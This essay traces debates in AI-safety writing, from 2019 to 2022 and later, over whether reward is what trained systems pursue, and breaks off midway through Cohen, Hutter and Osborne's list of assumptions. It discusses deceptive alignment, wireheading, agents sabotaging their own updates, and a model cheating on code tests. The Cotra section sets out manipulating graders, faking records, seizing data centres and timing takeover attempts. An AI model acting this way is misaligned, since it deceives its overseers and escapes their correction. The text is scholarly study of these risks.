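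Van Merwijk later argued that the account of deception makes no sense unless reward merely reinforces what is already in the network. That seems right, because if reward were the agent's goal by definition, the agent would have no other goal to protect. The deceptive agent keeps its goal only because its *behaviour* earns a good score, and the update depends on the score. So the paper passes the stricter test for an implied view, since it not only states that reward is not the agent's goal by definition but also needs that claim for its argument.

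Hubinger and colleagues came especially close here to Turner's account of reward as something that shapes thinking. They pointed out that an update after a bad score might improve the agent's planning rather than its goal, so that it no longer makes mistakes anyone can detect. An update changes how a network works, and the designers do not choose which part of it changes. Most of the paper, though, is about which finished systems would score well and so survive, rather than about individual updates.

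### What the paper commits itself to

Hubinger and colleagues explicitly distinguished what a system "is *optimized* to do" from what it optimizes for, if anything. They did not regard this distinction as wholly new. They called a mismatch between the two a kind of "reward-result gap", a term Jan Leike and others had used in 2018 for the difference between the reward function used in training and the one the system's behaviour seems to follow.

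"Risks from Learned Optimization" takes the opposite view from Turner on the claim about goals. It says that programmers specify "an objective function that captures what we want the system to do". It also divides the work of making an AI safe into two problems. *Outer alignment* means getting the base objective to match what the programmers want, and *inner alignment* means getting the mesa-objective to match the base objective. This division makes sense only if a reward function can be right or wrong as a statement of a goal. Someone who sees reward as a schedule of reinforcement has no reason to want the network's goal to match it, just as a dog trainer has no reason to want the dog to value biscuits above everything else.

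The choice of words matters more in practice here than it did when van Merwijk and Turner argued over the word "objective". A researcher who accepts the two-part division will try to write a reward function that would be safe for a machine to maximize, and then try to make the machine maximize it. If the claim about goals is right, the first step might be unnecessary and the second might be harmful.

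Hubinger and colleagues did not predict in the paper that trained systems would mainly pursue something other than reward. They did expect most of the objectives that fit the training data to be the wrong ones, so they leaned towards thinking that a mesa-optimizer would ultimately want something other than the base objective. But they took seriously the possibility that long training would produce a system that wants the base objective. A deceptively aligned system would also work for a high score throughout training, as a means to its own ends. Under Turner's behavioural definition of a reward optimizer, it would be hard to distinguish from a system that values reward for its own sake.

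Wanting the base objective could also mean two different things. In the maze, the base objective is a function of what happens in the maze, so an agent that wanted exactly that would want to reach doors and have no interest in tampering with the counter that records how many it has reached. But "expected return" could equally mean the number on the counter, and an agent that wanted that number would wirehead if it could. Hubinger and colleagues did not discuss wireheading, so they did not need to choose between these meanings. Their best outcome, a network that has fully adopted the base objective, covers both a harmless agent that wants to reach doors and the machine in Bostrom's chapter 12.

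### Mikulik's version

*Utility ≠ Reward* adapts Mikulik's 2019 summer school talk about the same work. Mikulik credited the core ideas to an equal collaboration with Hubinger, van Merwijk and Joar Skalse, so the essay is also fair evidence of what the other three thought. A reader who later nominated the essay for a prize said its title was probably the most important point in the longer paper.

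Parts of the essay go further than the paper. Mikulik did not want "mesa-optimizer" to mean only a system that searches for the best plan. Mikulik thought a system that competently pursued a goal without being a maximizer would be just as worrying, and took the word "optimiser" more or less as a metaphor. This drops a restriction that matters for Turner's argument, which covers whatever reward produces in a network, including loose bundles of habits. Under the paper's strict definition, such a network has no mesa-objective.

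Mikulik also doubted that safety had to be divided into outer and inner alignment. A third option, "end-to-end alignment", would set up training so that the system ends up with a good goal, without first writing that goal into the reward. Mikulik was drawn to the idea of focusing on the goal the system ends up with and treating everything else, which would include reward, as "merely levers that influence the outcome". This is very nearly the claim about goals that Turner made three years later, but Mikulik offered it only as something to explore, conceded that it was unclear how it would work, and elsewhere in the essay still spoke of reward as an objective.

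Mikulik opens the essay by saying that the distinction between a system's reward and its goal is crucial for clarity about AI alignment, "yet is rarely drawn". If the people who drew it most clearly in 2019 thought that their colleagues rarely did, it is hard to maintain that everyone in the field had always drawn it.

### Reward as a signal for training

A few months before the mesa-optimization paper came out, K. Eric Drexler, of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, made the point as part of a different argument. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that advanced AI would more likely be a large collection of services than a single agent with a will of its own. Section 18 is titled "Reinforcement learning systems are not equivalent to reward-seeking agents".

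Drexler distinguished a training system from what it produces, which the phrase "RL agent" conflates. Developers build the training system, which runs agents, records what they do and uses an algorithm to produce better ones. The system gives out rewards but does not seek them. Its product need not be an agent, since researchers had used reinforcement learning to design the layout of image-recognition networks. Drexler wrote that rewards are sources of information for training but "are not sources of value for agents".

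Drexler's main evidence was how engineers treat rewards. DeepMind had trained agents on many Atari video games, which score on different scales. A game of Pong ends between −21 and 21, while other games give thousands of points. If these scores were amounts of value, one could add them up, and a good agent would almost ignore Pong. Instead, the researchers kept adjusting the scale of each game's rewards so that the agent would learn from all of them. Drexler also pointed to the extra rewards that designers add to guide an agent, such as the robot's small reward for each step towards the bin.

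This is good evidence for Turner's second claim, that a reward function is not a statement of goals, at least as engineers use it. It is weaker evidence about what goes on inside the trained agent. A network could still learn to pursue the adjusted number, whatever the engineers meant by it, and Drexler did not rule this out. He granted that reward-seeking agents are sometimes a useful model, and wrote only that current and future systems "need not conform" to it. He also did not think the distinction made reinforcement learning safe. A system trained to maximize the flow of money into an account and allowed to act on the internet might bet against a company and then crash a power grid.

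Section 18 of Drexler's report probably has the best claim of anything published before 2022 to have anticipated both of Turner's conceptual points. When a commenter quoted it to him, Turner agreed that it had made them well before he did. It does not explain how an update changes what a network computes. It also bears on the historical charge, because Drexler complained that AI safety discussions "sometimes" treated reinforcement learning systems as agents that seek to maximize reward. Hubinger and colleagues thanked Drexler for comments on their paper and cited his report as agreeing with them about the difference between a learning process and what it produces, so the two 2019 statements are not entirely independent.

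In *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, described more directly how the objective function influences a trained system. Ngo called it the most powerful of the tools people have for influencing such a system, which also include its architecture, training environment and algorithm. In Ngo's account, the objective function is powerful because samples drawn from it shape the system's motivations and thinking, but it does not *define* those motivations. Ngo concluded that people should worry less about what would happen if a machine pushed an objective function to its extreme, because the extremes never come up in training and would probably involve tampering. They should think instead about which kinds of mind the whole training set-up favours.

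The advice about extremes makes the same point as the example of the robot that never finds its button. It assumes that the extremes stay out of reach during training, which is a safer assumption for taking over the world than for fooling a tired human grader. Otherwise, Turner would need to change little in this passage beyond Ngo's continued use of the term "objective function" and the lack of a prediction about whether trained systems would pursue reward. Ngo later described the section as an attempt to convey a change of mind, and counted "past Richard" among those who had made the mistake.

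### An agent and a demon

None of these statements fully covers planning agents. Hubinger and colleagues had suggested that designers might avoid some kinds of misalignment by building the planner themselves and training a separate part to predict reward. The system would then choose plans by predicted reward, largely by design. They warned that the predictions could still go wrong in unfamiliar situations. Even so, such a system looks much more like Bostrom's reward-seeker than a policy gradient learner does.

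Byrnes (2021), in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, argued that even this system would generally not be trying to maximize its reward signal. Byrnes imagined an agent called DEDRA, which makes plans according to its desires, and a small demon that can edit those desires. The demon stands for the learning algorithm and is unrelated to Yudkowsky's. If DEDRA expects 10 points of satisfaction from something and the reward turns out to be −5, the demon lowers the desire for it. The demon doesn't understand the world, so it uses crude rules, such as adjusting the desire for whatever DEDRA was thinking about at the time. The two together can be described as maximizing reward, but DEDRA does the planning, and it wants food, friends, or whatever else the demon has made desirable.

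DEDRA could come to want the reward signal itself, if it was thinking about that signal when a reward arrived. Byrnes gave several reasons to expect other desires to form first. One is that the demon acts only on surprises. Suppose eating a sweet gives a reward of 10, and each time the demon closes half the gap between desire and reward. After ten sweets, DEDRA's desire for them has reached 9.99. If DEDRA now learns that sweets cause a certain signal in its brain, and thinks about that signal while eating the eleventh, the demon has only about 0.01 of surprise left to credit to anything, so DEDRA has almost no desire for the signal.

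The argument holds only while the sweets and the signal go together. If DEDRA gets the signal without a sweet, the reward is a surprise again and the demon will start to make the signal desirable. The argument also depends on the order of events, since an agent that understood its reward signal from the beginning would have no earlier desire that could keep it from wanting the signal. Byrnes therefore expected a "weak wireheading drive", a wish for more reward other things being equal, rather than a strong one that crowds out everything else. Byrnes called it "a complicated and interesting question" whether a robot would try to grab the remote control that delivers its reward.

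This is the first of these statements that resembles Turner's third claim. It has almost the same qualification that Turner added a year later, and it explains how reward builds up desires step by step. It is more cautious than Turner's claim and concerns a kind of system that the September 2023 note excluded from Turner's essay. Byrnes did not find it reassuring. An agent with any lasting desires has a reason to stop a demon from changing them, as a parent would resist a treatment that made them stop loving their children, so Byrnes expected DEDRA to sabotage the demon by default.

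In July 2021, Byrnes described the state of opinion in two ways that are hard to reconcile. Byrnes wrote that, for learners without built-in planning, the difference between reward and goal was "by now a very familiar story on this forum", with dozens of posts about it. But Byrnes also wrote that even experts "sometimes sloppily talk" as if reinforcement learners plan to maximize future reward, and cited *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online*, by Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, as an example. Leike had helped to introduce the "reward-result gap" in 2018, so at least one of those experts already knew the difference. The example may also be a little unfair, because *Pitfalls* is about designs in which an agent learns its reward function and optimizes for it at the same time, and an agent built this way does pursue reward, or its best guess at it.

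## The 2022 exchange between Turner and his critics

Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* quoted Byrnes, who had written a year earlier that experts "sometimes sloppily talk" as if reinforcement learners plan to maximize reward. Turner said Byrnes was too kind, because he thought many of these experts believed what they wrote.

Turner published the essay in July 2022, after many conversations in which Quintin Pope questioned his assumptions. He was no longer sure which of them had thought of the idea. In the comments, several established AI safety researchers accepted much of the argument but denied that it was new or that many people had needed to hear it.

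### Pizza, rubbish and a renamed reward

Turner's first example is a person who goes out for pizza with friends. The taste releases reward in the brain, and the brain then strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to it, a process known as credit assignment. The person may have thought that seeing friends would be fun and that the pizza shop was nearby, and also went through the routine of taking out a wallet. All of these become more likely in similar situations. None of them is about reward, so strengthening them does little to make the person want reward.

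If the person had been thinking "this pizza is going to be so rewarding", credit assignment would have strengthened that thought too. After enough such evenings, the person would do things because they expected reward. Turner accepted this as one path to wireheading, but he thought the most direct way to become a reward optimizer is to already be making decisions for the sake of reward.

Turner admitted he was not certain that such English sentences fairly describe changes to a network, but he thought his description was still better than the usual talk of maximizing reward. His doubt is reasonable because REINFORCE adjusts whichever parameters made the action more likely, and these need not correspond to any thought a person could put into words.

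Turner then suggested replacing the word "reward", which sounds pleasant, with "cognition-updater". In his example, a person trains an AI by pressing a cognition-updater button whenever the AI puts rubbish in a bin. The AI eventually learns what the button does and considers pressing it, which would make it more likely to press it again. Turner asked why the AI should want that, when training has strengthened its thoughts about rubbish and never any thoughts about getting updates.

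In a footnote, Turner included a reason from Pope that an AI might seize its reward button. The AI would probably want to prevent anyone from using the button to change its values. Pope classed this as seeking power rather than reward. A writer who had predicted that a trained machine would seize its reward button could therefore be right about its behavior even if they were wrong about its motive.

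### Selection and convergence

Turner expected readers to object that training selects for high reward. He replied with examples from evolution and of things that always accompany reward, and he also argued from the order of events. An AI trained to put rubbish in a bin will come to care about rubbish before it understands reward. Once it understands reward, it won't press the reward button, because it can foresee that doing so would make it care about the button instead and that less rubbish would then reach the bin. Turner thought most people don't wirehead for the same reason. They have come to care about dogs, for example, and a wireheaded version of themselves would not.

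Yudkowsky had made nearly the same argument in 2001 about an AI whose goals people had written in. Turner applied it to goals produced by training, so it matters when the AI first presses the reward button. If it does so by accident early on, the reward will strengthen that habit before any other goal can oppose it. Turner proposed keeping the button out of reach until the AI can predict the effects of pressing it, just as parents should keep cocaine out of the crib. This is sensible advice for a physical button, but it is harder to follow when people grade a model's written answers, because the model can come across any flaw in their grading from the start.

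Another likely question was why an early AI would not think "if binning this leads to reward, then pick it up" and have *that* thought strengthened. Turner asked in return why an AI working in a blue room would not think the same about making the wall blue. He argued that people single out reward for no good reason. One reason to single it out is that reward is present in every task, while an AI trained on many tasks will leave the blue room. Turner raised this objection himself further down, noting that training on both mazes and sonnets might strengthen thoughts about reward each time, while only mazes would strengthen thoughts about mazes. He replied that such training selects just as strongly for systems that simply do the rewarded activities. He also said that he had not yet analysed reinforcement learning that starts from a pretrained language model, which is how developers went on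 to train the leading systems.

Convergence theorems show that certain methods find the best policy. Turner illustrated them with value iteration, which repeatedly updates the value of each situation from the values of the situations next to it. Suppose pizza at home brings a reward of 1 at every step, and a drug 100 steps away brings a single reward of 1,000. With a discount of 0.99, staying at home for ever is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, while the trip is worth 1,000 × 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 366. Each round of updates carries the drug's value one step closer to home, so it arrives after about 100 rounds. From then on, the best policy under the updated values is to travel.

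Turner argued that if such a convergence theorem applied to people, their learning algorithm could force them to become drug addicts. It can't, because nobody knows what every action leads to, and nobody tries everything. He concluded that the theorems do not apply "even in spirit". One commenter thought they applied a little, since some people travel abroad for drugs and some become addicts. The commenter's view seems better put, since real learners find some of the most rewarding options and miss others, and a convergence theorem does not help to predict which.

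### What needed rethinking, and who had been wrong

Turner concluded that any argument starting from reward optimization was now suspect until someone supported it in another way. He thought wireheading had never been a likely problem for trained systems, unless someone could give a specific account of how thoughts about acquiring reward would come to dominate. He also thought researchers should stop looking for a reward function that would be safe to maximize, because training would not produce a system that maximizes it, and should ask instead how to develop good thinking inside the system. He still saw some use in asking what training selects for, mainly to come up with possible failures whose mechanisms people could then examine.

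Turner attributed the mistaken view to "many people", including, in a footnote, the textbook authors Sutton and Barto. He thought most practitioners also treat reward as a measure of how good each state or action is, with one prominent exception, the extra rewards that designers add to guide a learner. In an appendix, he quoted other well-known papers on reinforcement learning and said that he had held the mistaken view himself.

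In footnotes to his 2022 essay, Turner exempted some people from his criticism. He wrote that he had met "several alignment researchers" who already understood the point, though perhaps not in so many words. He also cited Mikulik's 2019 essay for the difference between being optimized by reward and optimizing for it, and said that his own essay went further. The people he named as having made the mistake were reinforcement learning researchers, not Bostrom, Yudkowsky or any other early writer on AI risk. Criticism of the founding texts on AI risk came later.

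Daniel Filan, another AI safety researcher, thought the passages in the appendix were all correct. One of them describes the agent's job as finding a policy that maximizes reinforcement in the long run. Filan took this to mean that people design the reward and the algorithm looks for a policy that earns a lot of it. A second passage mentions animals that learn to optimize the sum of their future rewards. Filan argued that "rewards" there means things animals value, such as cheese, so the sentence is true almost by definition. Turner agreed that this would be a good counterpoint if the reading were right, but objected that the paper goes on to add up rewards, which can't be done with instances of finding cheese. Filan replied that the paper loosely uses one word for both the cheese and the number that measures its value.

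Filan's reading of the first passage seems right, since the passage describes a search for a policy and leaves open what goals that policy would have. The quotations show that the field's language makes the mistake easy to make, but they are weaker evidence that the people who used that language had made it.

### Was it all in the 2019 paper?

Van Merwijk wrote that the essay's basic conceptual point seemed to be "entirely contained" in the paper by Hubinger and colleagues, and asked whether he was missing something. Turner answered that the improbability of wireheading was only half of his essay, and that the other half was that a reward function is a different kind of thing from a utility function. The 2019 paper consistently calls reward functions "objectives", and Turner could not find the second half of his argument when he skimmed it, even though he knew what to look for. He acknowledged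 that van Merwijk might have understood it privately.

Van Merwijk was right that "Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) contains the essay's claim about definitions, but it does not contain the other two claims. The paper treats reward functions as statements of goals, and it does not predict that trained systems would mainly pursue something other than reward.

Turner then said that plenty of people had discussed what training selects for, and asked, more narrowly, who had discussed which computations get strengthened when a reward arrives. He compared calling reward an objective to calling a blue cake red. Van Merwijk replied much later that this understanding of reward was "absolutely" core to the 2019 paper, because the paper's account of deception depends on it. He added that he was not claiming the paper had communicated the point well, "just that it was understood".

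Turner accepted that the 2019 authors had good implicit models of what reward does. He was frustrated that when he explained the point, people repeatedly told him that it was obvious or that they had already thought of it. Some of them then went on making what he considered the same mistake, and when he looked for earlier statements of the point, he found almost none. He said he would change his mind if he saw several comments from before his essay, by people he had not influenced, that clearly described reward as shaping a network's computations.

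Van Merwijk offered a different explanation. One person understands something and writes an explanation. A second person reads it without understanding, works the matter out alone, and writes a new explanation, convinced that the first person lacked the insight. A third person then does the same to the second. Van Merwijk suspected that Turner was the second person. He argued that, by the standard of Turner's own complaint, Turner's explanation had failed too if people kept making the mistake afterward. Van Merwijk also objected to the word "implicit". He wrote that he and his co-authors had understood the point explicitly, and that for some time he had been telling people, mostly away from the forum, not to expect wireheading unless the option was available during training.

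This account of how explanations fail is plausible, but it does not support the broader claim that everybody knew. Van Merwijk said he was still surprised by people who had read the 2019 paper and thought certain wireheading scenarios made sense. If so, the paper shows what its authors understood but is a poor guide to what its readers understood.

Turner's request for earlier statements got some answers. One was Drexler's 2019 report. In a later discussion, a forum member pointed to another, their own post from December 2019. It described a network trained by reinforcement learning to find keys in a maze, which might simply head for the nearest key. The member asked whether such a network was optimizing anything and answered, "Hardly, it's just applying a heuristic." They remembered that many readers disagreed at the time, often because they thought of humans as roughly optimizers themselves.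 So the idea was on the forum by the end of 2019, though still disputed. Neither text covers how each reward changes a network's computations, which Turner thought was the missing part.

Turner also went back to Mikulik's essay and was "pleasantly surprised." He became more confident that at least some people had understood these points, although other things had meanwhile made him less confident about the field in general.

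### Understood when asked

Hubinger was more concerned with who understood the point by 2022 than with who had made it first. He wrote that the 2019 paper was "extremely explicit" that nobody knows how to get an agent that actually optimizes for a specified reward function. He agreed that many alignment researchers "used to be making this mistake", but thought that most serious ones had since come to understand the distinction.

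If many researchers used to make the mistake and most no longer did, they must have learned better, and the 2019 paper probably helped. Hubinger therefore conceded much of Turner's point about the past but disputed his account of the present.

Turner's evidence that researchers still made the mistake was mostly private. A senior researcher had made it while predicting the outcome of a training scenario, and had acknowledged it. Another respected researcher seemed to make the same mistake some time after discussing the essay with him. Turner named neither, so nobody else could check these accounts. He said he was still explaining the point about once a week, and that Hubinger and Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, were the two people he would most have expected to know it already.

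Shah also often explained the point. He thought the people he explained it to had some understanding of it, but that it "mostly hasn't propagated into some parts of their other reasoning about alignment". This is the most useful description in the exchange, because it explains how Hubinger could see researchers who understood the point while Turner saw researchers who failed to apply it. The same researcher can correctly explain how a policy gradient works and, on another day, predict that a trained model will want reward because it was trained on reward.

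Turner drew a similar distinction. He thought people had grasped the point only if they did not keep making statements that contradicted it, while others might be satisfied if someone admitted it when pressed. Turner's standard is more demanding but hard to apply fairly, because many of the suspect statements can also be read in a way that doesn't contradict the point.

Turner had that difficulty himself with "Reward is Enough", a paper that Sutton co-wrote. Its hypothesis is that maximizing reward is enough to drive behaviour with most of the attributes of intelligence. Turner called this obviously wrong. He had searched for 15 minutes for an expert who said so, found none, and concluded that reinforcement learning researchers "don't get it". Ngo quoted the paper's summary and pointed out that reward could drive intelligent behaviour whether or not the trained system aims at reward. Turner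 reread the paper, realized he had misunderstood part of it, and provisionally withdrew his comment. He admitted that he had not tried hard enough to read other people's work charitably, but he still thought that Sutton and his co-authors had missed the key points.

Ngo compared Turner's complaint to the mistake of thinking biologists are confused when they say that evolution optimizes for genetic fitness, just because humans do not aim at it. He preferred to distinguish what the training algorithm optimizes from what the policy optimizes. He predicted that most reinforcement learning researchers would give sensible answers if asked in those terms, a prediction that a short survey could have tested.

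Ngo admitted that he had once made the mistake himself, but he thought Turner had put the point far too strongly and had overestimated how many other people had been wrong. He wrote that Turner should look for ways to read whole lines of work as consistent with his point before declaring them suspect. He suggested starting with a recent report by Ajeya Cotra, which argued that trained systems could end up seizing power.

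Turner answered that he had considered going through Cotra's report for disagreements but had decided that people would be less defensive if he offered them a new way of thinking instead. He had also considered whether most researchers understood the point while "somehow reliably emitting statements" that suggested they did not, but he thought this unlikely. Leaving out names may have been tactful, but it weakened the historical argument, because without quotations from particular alignment researchers, readers of the essay could not judge how common the mistake was among them.

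Ngo and Turner disagreed less in practice than their slogans suggested. Ngo did not want to give up on better reward functions, because they are among the few tools people have for shaping a system. If people reward an agent for lying, for example, it will probably become less honest. Turner accepted this common-sense point but doubted that anyone could tell how a more elaborate improvement in the reward would change the thinking inside a network.

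### Christiano's objection

Paul Christiano raised the most substantial objection. He agreed that trained policies are "probably not purely described as optimizing anything". But he argued that when a system has a sophisticated understanding of the world, choosing whatever it expects to earn reward will tend to outperform trying to complete the task, so training should come to favour the first approach over time. The two approaches earn different amounts of reward because reward never quite matches the task unless designers take "extraordinary pains" to make it do so.

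The update rule from the robot example shows how small the difference can be. Suppose a system has two habits, doing the task and doing whatever will score well. On 19 tasks out of 20, each earns a reward of 1. On the twentieth the grader makes a mistake, and only the score-seeking habit earns anything. The average rewards are then 0.95 and 1. If the system follows the score-seeking habit with probability p, the slope of expected reward with respect to the log-odds is

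0.05p(1 − p)

With a learning rate of 0.1, a system that starts at p = 1 per cent takes about 21,600 average updates to reach p = 50 per cent. If the grader errs on only one task in 100, it takes about 108,000. If the grader never errs, the slope is zero and the habit does not grow. A low but steady error rate is enough to make the habit common, provided the habit already exists and training lasts long enough.

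In the appendices to *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, Cotra (2022) also put the burden of proof on anyone who expects a powerful model not to do whatever scores best. She wrote that such a person is essentially claiming to know of a particular way in which gradient descent consistently falls short.

Turner claimed that a capable agent can influence its own training. Suppose an agent has learned to want raspberries, which have earned it a reward of 1, and a new maze contains a blueberry worth 100. The agent foresees that if it eats the blueberry, training will make it pursue blueberries, and it will collect fewer raspberries. It therefore avoids the blueberry, so training never reinforces blueberry-seeking.

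Jacob Cannell, another commenter, found this combination bizarre. He argued that an agent that can predict how an update will change it can also predict the reward, and should take the blueberry. He bet that EfficientZero, a system that plans with a learned model, would do so. Turner answered that people noticed how vices take hold long before they knew anything about reward circuits in the brain. Cannell was right about planners that score actions by predicted reward, but Turner's agent scores them by raspberries. The dispute was over which of these two agents training would produce.

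Byrnes took a position between them. He would have limited the essay to a narrower class of algorithms and written that agents won't *necessarily* try to maximize reward. But he agreed that an agent that had come to want the task done might avoid situations that would change that desire, as a person avoids addictive drugs. Christiano replied that an agent would learn to want the task instead of the reward only if the two matched perfectly in practice, which he called "an extremely strong condition".

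Lukas Finnveden then argued that if reward and task differ only in rare and extreme situations, such as a takeover of the reward system, an agent could plausibly avoid all of those situations. He thought this much less plausible if small differences turn up everywhere, for instance because an AI can almost always do slightly better by working out what its human rater will like. Byrnes agreed, other things being equal, but noted that regularization, which discourages certain kinds of network during training, could favour a policy that earned slightly less reward.

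Finnveden's distinction explains much of the disagreement. Turner's argument is strongest against wireheading in the strict sense, where a system gets reward without doing the task through one drastic act. It is weakest where fallible people or programs grade thousands of answers. Even with such grading, a system that has learned to please its graders may pursue their approval rather than the number used in the update rule.

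Christiano also thought that humans were weak evidence for Turner's view. He argued that human brains seem to do much besides learn from reward, and that people do have a fairly strong desire for thriving grandchildren, which he expected further selection to strengthen. Turner replied that he needed evolution only as a counterexample to the inference from "selected for X" to "optimizes for X". A single counterexample would refute the claim that this inference always holds, but it does much less to weaken Christiano's argument, which offered only a reason to expect reward-seeking.

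Turner had asked for a detailed story of how a reward-seeking agent could arise, and Wei Dai supplied one. In his story, the agent can see its reward as one of its inputs. Out of curiosity, it notices that the reward depends on its behaviour and wonders whether trying to increase the reward would be good or bad. At first it answers "bad", but a small change that made it answer "good" would raise its reward, so training pushes it in that direction.

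Pope objected that policy gradient methods can't reinforce an answer that the agent never tries. Another commenter thought training would still push the agent toward that answer. If the agent answers "good" even once in a thousand times, and then earns more reward, REINFORCE will make that answer slightly more likely. If the probability is practically zero, Pope is right, except that training on similar questions may also affect this answer.

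Dai also asked how anyone could find such a story without first paying attention to the hypothesis. Turner thought this was a good point and softened the line in the essay that had prompted it. He also changed his wording after Ngo complained that no one imagined thoughts about reward arising by magic, since any sufficiently intelligent system would know about reward. Turner agreed that it would and replaced "magically" with "automatically". Ngo then argued that if such a system is likely to value reward as a means to other things, it could plausibly also come to value reward for its own sake.

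Christiano argued from what training would favour, and he accepted that the conclusion might fail. His argument did not require him to believe that reward is *by definition* what a trained system pursues. Yet when Turner listed his evidence that researchers had not absorbed the essay's points, he included his doubt about whether he and Christiano were "on the same page", while admitting that he found Christiano's views hard to follow. This is a weakness in Turner's informal tally of confused colleagues. Someone who expects trained systems to seek reward may have confused what a system is trained on with what it wants, or may have understood the difference and disagreed with Turner about what training will produce, and we cannot tell which from the forecast alone.

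### What people remember believing

Some of the best evidence comes from readers who say they were wrong. Olli Järviniemi, who later reviewed *Reward is not the optimization target*, first learned about the problem of misaligned inner goals from the 2019 paper and popular accounts of it. He could repeat terms such as "base optimizer" but had not really understood them. Some months later he read Turner's essay and "then it clicked". He anticipated the objection that surely nobody makes the mistake Turner described, and answered, "definitely some people do. I did."

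Järviniemi's account supports both sides of the argument over priority. Van Merwijk was right that the 2019 paper contained the idea, but an interested reader had still missed it, as Turner would have predicted. Another commenter wrote that the essay had explained something important they had not understood before, and that they were reconsidering several related beliefs about AI.

Järviniemi later withdrew his review because, he explained, he felt unsure about the details of the algorithms and was conforming to people who disagreed with Turner on related topics. When he restored it, he added that he considered various forms of reward-seeking very likely and that the essay's basic point didn't rule them out. He gave the example of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had cheated on tests of whether its code worked. His first account of what he used to believe is still credible, but the episode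 shows how easily other people influence what we are willing to say we believe.

Turner, Ngo and Järviniemi each admitted to having held the mistaken view. Such admissions generally deserve more trust than memories of having been right, because they are unflattering to the speaker. But each of the three can speak with authority only about himself, and Hubinger gave no names or numbers for his "many".

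A person's memory of having understood something can also be good evidence if it is tied to something they did at the time. Shah gave a careful example in a later discussion, after Turner objected to the claim, in a sentence Shah had co-written about five years earlier, that systems trained with reinforcement learning "only optimize features specified in the reward function". Shah said that this was not literally true but was a reasonable shorthand. He expected that he had understood the point when he wrote the sentence, but found it hard to know what he had known then. He was confident only about the period from late 2021. By then he was working on a project about trained systems that pursue the wrong goal in new situations, and almost every example had required him to predict a specific way reward would fail to be the target.

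Van Merwijk's argument from deception also rests on a dated paper. Such evidence can show that a particular person understood the point by a particular year, but establishing that "we always said this" would take public statements by more than a few people, from the beginning. The earliest dated statements about AI training that came up in these discussions are from 2019.

One commenter on Turner's essay objected that reinforcement learning agents must, by definition, optimize for reward: "If they do not do that, they are not RL agents." Turner replied by writing out the policy gradient and pointing out that it contains no instruction for the agent to aim at reward.

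## Authors who kept arguing that trained systems would seek reward

The commenter who insisted that reinforcement learning agents must optimize for reward was arguing from a definition. Several better-known authors also predicted in 2022 or later that trained systems would seek reward, so they can't have always held Turner's opposite prediction. But they mostly argued that something about training or competence would lead a system to care about its reward.

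### Cotra's training game

Ngo had suggested Turner test his point on Ajeya Cotra's report, *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, published the same month as Turner's essay. Cotra imagined a company called Magma that trains a neural network called Alex to do scientific research at a computer. Alex first learns to predict and to imitate people. Magma then trains it by reinforcement learning on many different tasks, and much of the reward comes from human judgements. Cotra assumed that Magma builds the most powerful system it can, that this method works, and that the company takes only basic precautions against a takeover.

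Alex has to understand the world well to do research, and Cotra expected it to understand its own training too. She compared it to a student who knows how a professor's politics affect the marks. People make systematic mistakes when they judge answers, so Alex sometimes gets more reward by telling them what they already believe. In one example, the Catholic Church trains Alex in the 1400s, and Alex discovers that the Earth goes round the Sun. It would probably get more reward for hiding this than for reporting it. In the general strategy, which Cotra called "playing the training game", Alex makes its behaviour look as good as possible and ignores what people intended whenever doing so gets more reward.

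She expected ordinary precautions to make Alex behave well from day to day without stopping it from playing the training game. If Magma hired more careful judges, the best-scoring strategy would be to manipulate them too. Honesty could at best score as well as playing the game, and only if Alex never encountered a case in training where it could see that deceit would score higher.

Cotra argued that Alex would get more reward for playing the game than for behaving in other ways. She also believed that training would find that behaviour, but she treated this as a separate question. Parts of the report sound like an argument from definition, such as her statement that Alex's training "pushes it to maximize its expected reward", but she explained in a footnote that by "incentivized" she meant only the first claim. In support of the second, she thought it risky to bet that training would be powerful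 enough to produce Alex and yet favour honesty when honesty consistently got less reward.

This argument is about where training ends up, and it skips most of the steps on the way. Turner had asked which thoughts get strengthened when a reward arrives, and Cotra said little about that. She did accept that a drive to help people would have raised Alex's reward early on, before Alex understood its situation. Turner could reply that such a drive might then protect itself. Cotra's answer was that a helpful Alex would still have to lie and manipulate to keep scoring well, as would an Alex with almost any other goal, so there would be no particular reason to expect training to produce the helpful one. The strength of this answer depends on how often honesty lowers reward, because training can't push against a helpful goal that scores as well as its rivals.

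The catastrophe comes after Magma puts many copies of Alex to work and people lose track of what the copies are doing. Cotra considered several things "maximize reward" could mean to Alex. It might care about a number in Magma's data centre, which it could control by seizing the data centre. It might care about the number that certain people enter, which it could control by taking hostages. Or it might care about those people's belief that it is doing well, which it could maintain by faking records. She stressed that Alex would then be generalizing *well*, since it would still be doing what earned reward in training.

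Cotra also argued that punishing failed takeover attempts would mostly teach Alex to wait for a better chance. Suppose obedience earns an average reward of 0.9, a successful takeover earns 1 and a failed one earns 0. Alex then expects more reward from attempting a takeover if its chance of success is above 90 per cent. If Magma gives failed attempts a reward of −9, the threshold rises to 99 per cent, so Alex waits longer but still has a reason to try.

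She then dropped the assumption that Alex wants reward. She found it "very plausible" that Alex would instead have a complicated set of motives, much as natural selection produced people who want companionship and prestige. She still expected a takeover, because Alex could satisfy most such motives better if people could not control or retrain it. So Cotra accepted the claim about definitions in July 2022 and built an argument that did not depend on the prediction about reward. Turner's point removes one of her two routes to takeover, though it is the one she described in more detail.

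### Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's experimenting agent

In 2012, Hutter thought that his ideal agent AIXI would probably not hack its reward. In *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward*, published ten years later, he, Michael Cohen and Michael Osborne argued nearly the reverse about advanced agents in general. In a popular summary for The Conversation, *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, Cohen and Hutter wrote that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learner "would likely be incompatible with the continued survival of humanity".

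The summary opens by describing reinforcement learning as letting software work out how to maximize its reward, which is the kind of sentence Turner complained about. The paper's argument has more to it than that. It concerns an agent that makes long-term plans towards a goal in an environment it does not fully know, and it needs six assumptions:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person does.
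2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning more, and acts rationally on them.
3. It has no strong bias against the idea that its goal concerns the physical reward signal, as opposed to whatever the designers meant the signal to report.
4. It can test cheaply which of these ideas is right.
5. If no theoretical argument rules out some achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it.
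6. An advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one in any contest that it is possible to win.

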